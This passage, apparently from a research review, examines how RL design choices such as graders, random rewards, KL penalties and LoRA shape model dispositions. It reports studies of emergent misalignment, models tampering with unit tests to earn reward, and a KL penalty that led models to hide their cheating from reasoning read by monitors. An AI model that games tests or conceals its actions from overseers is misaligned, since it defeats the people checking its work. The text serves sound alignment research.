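Published results may also make the effect look more common than it is. One reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through RL had failed and were never published. This is hearsay but plausible, since it is hard to tell whether an attempt failed because the effect was absent or because the training was badly tuned.

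### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The documents are the best supported of these explanations, followed by the starting model. A single four-arm experiment on Olmo 7B, the model that showed the largest effect, could test both, along with the variety of exploits. Half of the copies would be trained on documents about reward hacking. The other half would be trained on the same number of documents that explain the same programming tricks as ordinary features of Python, without mentioning AI, grading or cheating. Both halves would learn the exploits, but only the first half's documents would describe using them as misbehaviour by AI systems. Within each half, some copies would then train on tasks with three fixed exploits and others on tasks with many.

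If misalignment spread only in copies given documents about reward hacking, the documents would be responsible. If it spread only with three fixed exploits, the variety of exploits would be responsible. If it spread in all four arms, Yudelson and Ivanov's result would most likely be due to their choice of models, including the safety training those models had already received.

The three pairs of repeated runs in the UK results imply a standard deviation between seeds of about 16 points on Frame Colleague. With that spread, 20 runs, five in each of four arms, would be roughly enough to detect a 20-point average effect of either the documents or the variety of exploits. Each run should start from its own round of document training. Each arm also needs control runs with the exploits patched, on problems easy enough for the model to earn reward without cheating.

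## Changing the grader while keeping the prompts

Changing the domain of training usually changes the grader too. Researchers can separate the two effects by training copies of a model on the same prompts with different graders. Bottman and Oblomkov did this by varying the payoffs for bluffing, and Shen did it by adding a penalty for breaking rules.

### What an exact swap keeps fixed

In an exact swap, both arms have the same starting model, prompts, sampling settings, update rule and number of updates. Only the reward differs. If *Y*(*D*, *G*) is the rate of some behaviour after training on prompts *D* with grader *G*, the swap estimates

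$$\mathbb{E}[Y(D, G_1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(D, G_2)]$$

The subject matter is the same in both training runs, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but it can affect the size of the difference. For example, a grader that rewards bad advice might do more damage with medical questions than with math problems. Repeating the swap in several domains would show whether it does.

The two arms sample their first answers from the same model, but after one update their models differ, so they train on different answers. One arm may also run out of things to learn before the other. If 4 of a model's 16 answers to a question are right, rewarding right answers leaves 12 to change, while rewarding wrong answers leaves only 4. The same number of updates can therefore produce quite different amounts of learning.

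Swapping the grader therefore measures its whole effect, including its effect on the answers the model later learns from. A developer choosing between two graders would want to know this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. To do that, researchers could score one fixed set of answers in two ways, but the model would then no longer be learning from its own current answers.

### Rewarding right or wrong answers

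In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used opposite graders on the same prompts to train OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The prompts were generated requests for code or for advice about health, law or car maintenance. Another OpenAI model, o1, scored the answers, rewarding accurate advice or secure code in one arm and inaccurate advice or vulnerable code in the other. The researchers repeated the experiment with a "helpful-only" version of o3-mini, which had gone through similar post-training without the safety data.

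They then asked the models 44 questions unrelated to the training, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. A language model rated how malicious each answer was on a five-point scale, and the misalignment score was the share of answers with one of the top two ratings. Both starting models scored 0%. The models trained to be accurate never showed misalignment. In many of the domains, those trained to be inaccurate became more misaligned as training went on, and the increase was substantially larger for the helpful-only versions than for the safety-trained ones.

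This is good evidence that the reward mattered much more than the subject. Training on questions about cars had no harmful effect with one grader and made a model broadly malicious with the other. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the work, suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task. A good mechanic would excel at giving accurate car advice, but only someone willing to endanger the customer would excel at giving inaccurate advice. The models' written reasoning fits this idea. Models trained to give incorrect advice mentioned playing another character, such as "AntiGPT", on substantially more prompts than models trained to give correct advice.

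The amount of training differed between the two arms, as well as the grader, because Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints differently. They took the accurate models shortly after reward levelled off, and the inaccurate models at the last checkpoint before too many answers became incoherent. This difference probably matters little, since the accurate models showed no misalignment at any point.

One failed run leaves a larger gap. The safety-trained o3-mini never learned to earn the reward for bad health advice and did not become misaligned, so the comparison for that model covers only three domains. The researchers report three seeds for their supervised runs but mention no repeats for RL.

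Developers are also unlikely to reward bad advice on purpose. The experiment shows that the reward can determine whether training on a subject causes broad misalignment, but capability RL usually goes wrong in less obvious ways.

### A grader that misses cheating

An appendix to the same paper describes a more realistic swap. Two copies of a model in the o3-mini family trained on the same kinds of programming tasks. One had a weak grader that did not detect when the model altered the unit tests, and the other had a stricter grader. By the end of training, the first copy was cheating about 80% of the time and the second almost never. Wang and colleagues compared the two after the same number of training updates.

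Both copies scored 0% on the 44 questions, but they differed on narrower tests. One consisted of questions that required tools the model did not have, and confident answers counted as deceptive. Another gave the model a goal, such as making a program more efficient, that it could pursue by removing safety checks. On both tests, bad behaviour became more common over training with the weak grader and less common with the strict one. A third test, on whether the model invented facts about events after its knowledge cutoff, showed no such increase.

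This result falls between the studies in which cheating spread widely and those in which it did not spread at all. Claiming an answer without the tools to find it, or removing a check that gets in the way, is fairly similar to tampering with unit tests. The model seems to have learned to cut corners in similar situations without becoming generally malicious. A developer who only asked the model about its views and wishes would have found nothing wrong.

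### OpenAI's beneficial-trait study

Jagadeesh and colleagues tried the opposite, rewarding good behaviour in a small part of training to see whether behaviour improved elsewhere. They trained a baseline model entirely on OpenAI's standard RL mix, and a beneficial-trait model with the same total compute but 5% of it used for generated conversations. Each conversation tested one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction, in one of 12 domains, and had its own criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a user can't find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier and asks whether it is real, and a good answer retracts the claim.

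On held-out conversations testing seven of the traits, the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The beneficial-trait model also did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations that the researchers did not build from these traits, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. The gains included less lying on MASK and less cheating on School of Reward Hacks.

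The model did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real conversations with users, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. This makes it less likely that the model had learned to behave well only when it recognised a test, although recognising tests could still explain some of the larger average gain.

The study has three further arms, each compared with the same baseline:

| Arm | Conversations in the 5% | What they reward | Result |
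|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | All 12 domains | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 evaluations |
| Without health | Health and science left out | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental-health evaluations |
| Health only | Health | Beneficial behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations |
| Generic helpfulness | Same as all domains | Helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on any of 10 evaluations |

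The health-only arm had the most striking result, improving on the 19 evaluations by 11.3 points on average, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding problems rose from 0.136 to 0.400, even though the added conversations were about health. Its 3.7-point gain on a standard set of questions for emergent misalignment was not significant. Transfer also worked in the other direction, in the model trained without health and science conversations, so the training and the tests did not need to share a subject in either case.

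However, the three beneficial arms each replaced some ordinary training data with new conversations and new rewards, so none of them changed only the grader. A model might improve because it practised on difficult conversations about conflicting interests, whatever the grader rewarded, or because it had 5% less of the standard training.

The generic-helpfulness arm comes close to changing only the grader. It used the same conversations as the all-domain arm but rewarded helpfulness and following instructions instead of the beneficial traits. It produced no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the beneficial traits produced significant gains on seven. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that the reward, rather than the conversations alone, caused the broad improvement.

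That is probably right, but the researchers tested each arm against the baseline, not against the other arm. A significant gain in one arm and an insignificant one in the other are not enough to show that the arms differ. The researchers report that every corrected p-value for the helpfulness arm was at least 0.75. With ten tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction can raise a p-value of 0.075 to 0.75, so a modest gain on one or two evaluations remains possible. Comparing the two arms directly would be easy and more informative.

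The two rewards may also have differed in how much the model could learn from them. Criteria written for a particular conversation might separate good answers from bad ones more sharply than a general helpfulness score. If most answers received similar helpfulness scores, the model would have learned little from that 5% of its training. The arm would then show only that a weak training signal has a weak effect, not that rewarding helpfulness fails to improve honesty.

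### How far to trust the improvement

One result makes the lack of repeated runs especially worrying. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the beneficial-trait model scored 30.5% and the baseline 23.4%. A 7-point gain from replacing 5% of training with conversations is surprising. The model might have solved more problems because it cheated less, but the baseline might also have been an unlucky run, which would make every other model look better by comparison.

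The other arms provide some evidence that the baseline was not simply unlucky. Three runs that rewarded beneficial behaviour did better than the baseline. If the baseline had been unlucky, the run that rewarded general helpfulness should have done better too, but it did not clearly do so. With five runs in total, the three beneficial ones would rank highest by chance one time in ten. This is only a rough substitute for repeated seeds, since the researchers did not compare all the arms on the same evaluations.

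Refusals explain part of the improvement. The beneficial-trait model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On the prompts that both models answered, the average gain across 20 evaluations was 11 points. Seven of those evaluations test the traits used in training, and the average gain across the other 13 was about 6 points. There was no gain left on the tests for scheming and for deception in the model's written reasoning, so the beneficial-trait model may have done better on those two mostly by refusing more often.

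The better behaviour held up fairly well against attempts to undo it. Prompting the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but the beneficial-trait model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. After the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the score on the standard misalignment questions fell by 0.08 for the beneficial-trait model and by 0.36 for a model that had not gone through this RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that this second comparison can't show that the beneficial rewards gave the protection, because ordinary RL might have done the same.

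### Random rewards as a placebo

One control replaces the grader with a reward that doesn't depend on the model's answer, while keeping the prompts and the number of updates the same. Like a placebo in a drug trial, it separates the effects of what the grader rewards from the effects of being trained at all.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this with mathematical accuracy as the outcome. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with five different rewards. It started with an accuracy of 49.4% on MATH500, and these were the gains:

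| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains a boxed expression | 13.8 |

The random arm changed only the grader. The incorrect arm also changed the set of prompts, because it used only problems to which the model's most common answer was wrong. Rewarding correct answers produced a 29-point gain in this model, and rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three quarters as much, so the correctness of the rewarded answers does not explain the whole gain.

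Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. Without clipping, the random pushes up and down should cancel out. Suppose the rule stops pushing a token's probability once it is 20% above or below its old value. For a token with a probability of 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which is impossible, but the lower limit of 72% still applies. The rule therefore blocks some decreases and no increases, so random pushes tend to make an already likely token more likely. When the researchers removed clipping in three different ways, the steady improvement disappeared, and runs got better or worse depending on the random seed.

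This model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before RL and in over 90% after RL with random rewards. The habit helped this model. Forcing it to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, while the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 22 points. Random rewards also failed to help most other model families. In the 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that such gains may not be real improvements in capability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied a model's outputs are.

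### What the starting model can already do

A rival explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable RL results to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes changes inside the network that switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

Wu and colleagues, whose random-reward results for math came up earlier, argue that contamination isn't necessary. They think that poor rewards work when the starting model is already good at the task, which they measure by the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. They also trained models on logic puzzles and tested them on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and on Operation, a set of problems about newly defined operations. The table shows accuracy in percent:

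| Model | Test | Before RL | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BBH | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBH | 38.6 | 49.1 | 32.1 | 30.2 |

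The Operation results are the best evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers showed Qwen the first 60% of each question, it reproduced the rest exactly for 21% of MATH500 questions but for no Operation questions. Yet random rewards improved both models on Operation. Contamination could still account for some of Qwen's gain in math.

The evidence for the paper's explanation is less consistent. Qwen's ordinary accuracy was lower on Operation than on BBH, so the explanation depends on counting several attempts at each problem. Results were also mixed on another set of problems that the paper classed as within both models' abilities, where incorrect rewards lowered both scores.

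Correct rewards did better than random ones in every row of the table, so the reward matters. But random rewards also raised or lowered accuracy by 6 to 26 points. A random-reward control therefore has its own effect, which depends on the starting model and the test.

### A placebo for dispositions

With a placebo arm, the total change in a disposition divides into two parts:

$$Y_{\text{real}} - Y_{\text{start}} = (Y_{\text{placebo}} - Y_{\text{start}}) + (Y_{\text{real}} - Y_{\text{placebo}})$$

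Suppose a model lies 10% of the time before RL on math, 16% after RL with rewards for correct answers, and 14% after RL on the same prompts with random rewards. Four of the six extra points would then come from RL on those prompts and only two from rewarding correct answers, so it would be mostly wrong to attribute the increase to rewarding correct answers.

Similar effects on dispositions are plausible. If clipping strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, it could make an evasive model more evasive without any reward for evasion. This might also be mistaken for an effect of a particular domain, because different prompts bring out different habits.

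Shao et al. and Wu et al. measured only accuracy, and neither OpenAI study included a random-reward arm. The generic-helpfulness arm is the closest to a placebo in these studies of dispositions, but its reward still depended on answer quality.

A better placebo for that study would shuffle the beneficial-trait scores among the answers to each prompt. This would preserve the conversations and the spread of scores within each set of answers, but the scores would no longer depend on how the model behaved. The study would need several seeds, because random rewards can push different runs in different directions. The researchers should also compare the arms at several checkpoints. Random rewards took longer than the others to change Qwen's accuracy, so an early comparison could miss a slow placebo effect.

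## Separating the algorithm and the KL penalty from the domain

Training runs on different domains often also use different algorithm settings, because developers tune them to each domain. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength of KL penalty varies by domain and that math can do better with a weak penalty or none.

Researchers can separate the effect of the domain from that of the penalty by training on each domain with each setting. These rates of lying are invented:

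| RL domain | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 16% | 12% |
| Agentic tasks | 24% | 15% |

Agentic tasks produce more lying than math whether or not the KL penalty is used, by 8 points without it and 3 points with it. Someone who compared only the two tuned runs would miss this and conclude that the domain hardly matters, because the lying rate is 16% for math without the penalty and 15% for agentic tasks with it.

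In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used this crossed design to study forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. They ran GRPO on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles as training domains and a KL coefficient of either 0.05 or 0. They measured forgetting as the average drop on tasks outside the training domain, including two safety datasets. The penalty made little difference except when Llama models trained on instruction following, so its effect depended on both the domain and the model. Because the safety scores were averaged with the others, a change in safety could have gone unnoticed.

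They also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older method that does not compare answers within a group, while keeping the same prompts. They conclude that the choice of algorithm mainly affects how much a model learns, not how much it forgets. That holds for general knowledge and arithmetic, where neither algorithm caused a drop of more than 0.2 points. It is less convincing for instruction following, where Llama 3.1 8B gained about 18 points with either algorithm, but its average score on other tasks fell by 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO.

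### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π(*y*) be the probability that the trained model gives answer *y*, π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) the reference model's probability and *r*(*y*) the reward. RL with a KL penalty of strength β tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The solution is the reweighting that Cho and colleagues used in their safety argument:

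$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best model is π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

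Suppose the reference model cheats 1% of the time, cheating earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The odds of cheating start at 1 to 99, and the optimum multiplies them by exp(1/β):

| β | Final probability of cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The penalty's effect changes sharply over a fairly narrow range of the coefficient β. Most experiments use coefficients well below that range, such as Chen and colleagues' 0.05. At 0.05, even a behaviour with a reference probability of one in a million would end up at 99.8%. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so the same coefficient constrains the model less in a domain with larger rewards.

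A weak penalty still affects the choice between answers that earn the same reward. Their exponential factors are equal, so the optimum preserves the ratio of their reference probabilities. If the reference model solves a problem honestly nine times for every time it cheats, and the grader accepts both, the optimum keeps that ratio. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that preserving the ratio helps only when the reference model's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one of its experiments, training suppressed cheating on its own. Raising β to 0.3 removed that suppression and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten seeds.

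### Where real training departs from the optimum

Training can reinforce only the answers that a model samples. A behaviour with a probability of 1% has about a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16 answers. One with a probability of one in a million would appear in about one of every 62,500 groups, so a run could easily end before the model sampled it, whatever the formula predicts.

The KL penalty can also become too weak to correct a model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyses models that can either answer or abstain and that lose points for wrong answers. Let the model answer with probability σ(*v*), where *v* is a learned score, σ is the logistic function and *v*<sub>0</sub> is the reference model's score. The penalty pulls *v* back towards *v*<sub>0</sub> with a force proportional to σ′(*v*)(*v* − *v*<sub>0</sub>). If the reference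 model answers 99% of questions, the size of this product is about 1.15 when the trained model answers half of them but only 0.09 when it answers 1%. The reward gradient shrinks by the same factor σ′(*v*), so neither does much to bring back a model that has nearly stopped answering. A model that seems to have learned modesty may therefore be stuck abstaining because its training signal has almost vanished.

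The stated KL coefficient may not describe the penalty a model receives. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes an incorrect implementation that does not enforce the penalty at all. DeepSeek corrected a different flaw, in which the usual estimate could give enormous weight to tokens that were much less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that some developers adjust the coefficient, β, during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Others periodically replace the reference model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

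*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that early stopping and PPO's limits on each update also keep a model near its starting point, so setting the KL coefficient to zero does not let the model move freely. An arm with a coefficient of zero is better described as having no explicit KL penalty.

### Penalty strength and behaviour

The effect of the KL penalty on dispositions depends on the reference model and on what the reward encourages. *Safety Instincts* (2025) used RL to train models to resist attempts to elicit harmful answers. The trained model resisted 99.7% of the attempts with a KL coefficient of 0.0001 and 93.6% with 0.01, so the stronger penalty limited the improvement in safety. But with the weaker penalty, the score on a set of reasoning tasks fell by 5.6 points.

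A KL penalty may not help much when the reward is flawed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B against a language-model judge with KL coefficients from 0 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every coefficient. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues instead steered training towards solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the reward. This outperformed a KL penalty in several kinds of RL.

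*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a KL penalty can suppress emergent misalignment, but that a little further training without the penalty makes the misalignment appear. The penalty also made it much harder for models to learn harmless tasks that differed from their usual behaviour. A penalised model might therefore look better aligned partly because it has learned less.

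### Equal steps, equal reward or equal distance

Since equal numbers of updates can produce different amounts of learning, researchers have to choose what to hold equal when they compare two arms. In this invented example, the starting model lies 10% of the time, and KL distance means divergence from that model, measured per token on a shared set of prompts:

| Copy | Updates | Share of tasks solved | KL distance | Rate of lying |
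|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 200 | 40% | 0.05 | 12% |
| Math | 400 | 60% | 0.10 | 14% |
| Math | 800 | 70% | 0.20 | 18% |
| Agentic | 200 | 60% | 0.20 | 14% |

Which domain appears worse depends on whether the copies are compared at equal updates, equal reward or equal distance, even though all three comparisons draw on the same four checkpoints. After 200 updates each, the agentic copy has a higher lying rate than the math copy (14% against 12%). When both copies solve 60% of their tasks, and so have equal reward, they lie equally often. At an equal distance of 0.20, the math copy has the higher lying rate (18% against 14%).

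A developer with a fixed number of updates needs to compare domains at equal steps. Comparing at equal reward is more useful for measuring how much honesty declines for a given gain in skill, though solving 60% of math problems may not reflect the same skill level as solving 60% of agentic tasks. Comparing at equal distance shows whether one domain moves the model in a more harmful direction or merely moves it farther. It can't show the domain's total effect, since moving the model farther may be part of that effect.

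Some domains will move a model farther than others even under identical settings. In the ideal case, as β approaches zero, training keeps only the model's successful answers, in their original proportions. If the model originally succeeded with probability *q*, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is −log *q*. This is about 0.1 for a problem the model solved 90% of the time, but 4.6 for one it solved 1% of the time. A domain of hard problems might therefore look harmful simply because it requires a larger change.

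Comparing at equal steps can also make a delay look like prevention, as Shen's mixed runs showed. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes models rewarded for their own confidence instead of for correct code. The length of their answers eventually collapsed, and a KL penalty slowed this collapse but didn't prevent it. It is better to save checkpoints throughout training and report all three comparisons, or at least to choose one before seeing the results.

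### Whether KL distance predicts what a model loses

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the best-known argument for paying attention to distance. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, varying the settings for both RL and supervised training. The RL runs had no explicit KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks.

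Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a much smaller digit-image classifier, which the researchers could train to convergence, it accounted for 96%, while measures of how much the weights changed accounted for only 34% to 58%.

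Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea by intervention. For the digit task, they worked out which correct labels would require the smallest KL change and used supervised training to fit a model to them. This model forgot even less than the one trained with RL. They argue that RL usually forgets less because it learns from the model's own answers and so tends to find a nearby solution. This preference for the nearest solution is the "razor" of the title. They prove that, in a simplified setting with a reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient RL converges to the successful policy closest to its starting point.

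The theorem and the measurements use different directions of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. The theorem concerns KL(π‖π<sub>0</sub>), where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model, while the best predictor was KL(π<sub>0</sub>‖π). The difference hardly mattered in the digit network, where the theorem's direction accounted for 93% of the variation. It could matter more in language models after long training.

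Later tests give a weaker relationship. Across all their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL distance and forgetting, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Their results for GRPO on Llama 3.2 1B show why distance is a poor basis for comparing domains:

| Training domain | KL distance | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
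| Instruction following | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| General knowledge | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The model moved 27 times as far on arithmetic puzzles as on instruction following, yet its average score on other tasks rose slightly. Each distance was measured on that domain's own prompts, so the two may not be comparable. Measuring distance on shared prompts would avoid this problem when comparing domains.

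*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares several training methods. On one dataset, models that moved farther forgot more, but on a biomedical dataset the relationship was often reversed. Each correlation rests on only six data points, so this is weak evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues.

These studies mostly measured abilities. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) measured safety, which is more relevant here. They first used GRPO to improve the safety of a Mistral model and four Qwen2.5 models, of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on grade-school math with different learning rates and amounts of training. The farther a model moved from its safety-trained version, the more its safety score fell. Larger models' scores fell less.

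This suggests that KL distance is a useful warning sign for safety within one domain. It doesn't show that equal distances in math and agentic work would do equal damage, or that distance itself causes the loss, since a higher learning rate changes many things at once. There is even less evidence about honesty. The closest measure in *RL's Razor* is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and it is only one of the six benchmarks in the forgetting score.

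### A penalty that hid cheating in the reasoning

A KL penalty can also affect whether a model's reasoning reveals what the model is doing. In June 2026, the UK AISI team followed up on a difference between two models from its earlier work on reward hacking. Both had learned to cheat on coding problems, although their prompts told them not to. The model trained without a KL penalty reasoned openly about cheating, while the one trained with a penalty often cheated without mentioning it.

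The team repeated the comparison on Olmo 3 32B with three seeds, changing only the KL penalty, and each time the penalised model concealed its cheating more. Qwen2.5-32B often left the cheating out of its reasoning even without the penalty, but with it the rate of concealment rose to nearly 100%. The penalty had a coefficient of 0.02 and contributed only about 2% to 3% of the training loss.

The proposed mechanism is that the model could cheat without first reasoning about it, so the reward depended only on the code and did not favour honest reasoning. But the KL penalty also covered the reasoning, and pulled it back towards what the reference model would normally write, an ordinary attempt at the problem.

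This follows from the optimum for answers with equal rewards. Suppose the reference model openly plans to cheat in one of every 10,000 attempts and carries out the plan half the time, and that it cheats silently in one of every 1,000 of the other attempts. Silent cheating is then about 20 times as likely as open cheating under the reference model, and the optimum preserves that ratio.

The length of the reasoning may strengthen the effect. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) shows mathematically that a penalty summed over tokens weighs much more heavily on long stretches of text than on brief decisions. A stretch of reasoning typically has 100 to 500 tokens, while the decision to continue or stop may take only one.

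Two of the team's other experiments support the mechanism. Applying the KL penalty only to the code roughly halved the rate of concealment. Successful cheating earned a reward of 4, and subtracting 0.5 when the model concealed it made the reasoning open again.

The first of these results is also a problem for the explanation. If the penalty on the reasoning were the only cause, removing it should have eliminated the extra concealment, but much of it remained, and one reader pointed out that the account doesn't explain why. *RL's Razor* also proves that, in an idealised setting, RL preserves the reference model's ratios even without a penalty. On that basis, the unpenalised model should have preferred silent cheating too. Something else in training must have led it to reason openly. Attempts that planned to cheat may have been much more likely to succeed, but the researchers don't establish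 the cause.

A language model decided which reasoning mentioned cheating, and another reader asked whether anyone had checked its labels against human judgments. Indirect mentions are easy to miss, so a penalty that made the reasoning vaguer could be mistaken for one that made it dishonest. Three seeds are also few, though it is encouraging that the effect was in the same direction across them.

The result may not apply to harder exploits. The same three simple tricks worked on every problem, so the models had little need to reason about them. If a model had to work out a new exploit each time, the reward would favour reasoning about it, perhaps enough to outweigh the penalty. The researchers found that several commercial models could nearly always think of the exploits in existing test environments without reasoning, so it is plausible that exploits would need little reasoning in practice.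 They don't know whether frontier laboratories use such penalties.

If a developer used a penalty for agentic tasks but not for math, a monitor that read the models' reasoning might find fewer admissions of cheating after agentic training, even if both models cheated equally often. A study that compares domains should therefore measure cheating from the models' actions and treat the openness of their reasoning as a separate outcome.

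### Length penalties, clipping and low-rank updates

Length penalties often change along with the domain. DeepSeek lists one among its rewards for reasoning and agentic tasks, but not for general tasks, where a model scores each answer against criteria written for the prompt. It also trained Speciale, an experimental version of V3.2, on reasoning data alone and with a weaker length penalty. Any difference in honesty between Speciale and the standard model could come from the missing domains or from the weaker penalty.

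Shao and colleagues found that clipping can change a model's habits even when rewards are random, so the clipping limits should be the same in every arm. DeepSeek also uses a filter that drops answers with below-average rewards from the update if the model has changed too much since generating them. If one domain produces more of these outdated answers, the model will learn less from its failures there, even with identical settings.

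Researchers with small budgets often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking, used LoRA for its models with 7 and 8 billion parameters but updated all the weights of its models with 3 and 4 billion. A difference between the small and large models could therefore be due to the type of update instead of model size.

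LoRA does not reliably protect a model's earlier behaviour. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports heavy forgetting after ordinary LoRA training. A KL penalty of 0.01 nearly eliminated the forgetting, but a penalty of 0.001 left a significant amount. Those results come from supervised training, and LoRA may behave differently under RL. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that RL and supervised training change different parts of the weights, and that some advanced LoRA methods designed for supervised training work poorly for RL.

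Zhu and colleagues also found that RL changed the same regions of a given model's weights across different datasets and algorithms. The domains may still affect behaviour differently, since different changes within one region can have different effects. The number format can also affect such comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL seemed to leave many weights unchanged only because the usual 16-bit format rounded away small updates. With 32-bit numbers, RL left no weights unchanged, and the models performed just as well.

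## Comparing RL with supervised training on the same problems

If a model lies more after RL on math problems, RL may not be the reason, because any further training on math might have had the same effect. To check this, researchers can train another copy of the starting model with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions to the same problems. If that copy also lies more, the change doesn't depend on RL. If only the RL model lies more, some feature of RL is responsible, such as the rewards, training on the model's own answers or the larger number of answers.

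Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) requires solutions to imitate, whereas in RL the model writes its own. Researchers therefore must choose whose solutions the SFT model imitates and how many it sees per problem, and both choices can change the result.

### What "matched compute" can mean

A model with *N* parameters uses about 2*N* arithmetic operations to generate a token and about 6*N* to train on one. Suppose RL samples *G* answers of *L* tokens to each problem and trains on all of them, while SFT trains on a single answer of the same length. The costs per problem are

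$$C_{\text{RL}} = GL(2N + 6N) = 8GLN, \qquad C_{\text{SFT}} = 6LN$$

For an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,000-token answers and 16 samples, RL costs about 4.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per problem. Imitating one answer costs about 1.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>, some 21 times less. There are then three ways to match the supervised arm to RL:

| What the arms share | Answers imitated per problem | Operations per problem |
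|---|---|---|
| Equal prompts | 1 | 1.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Equal training tokens | 16 | 3.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Equal operations | About 21 | 4.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

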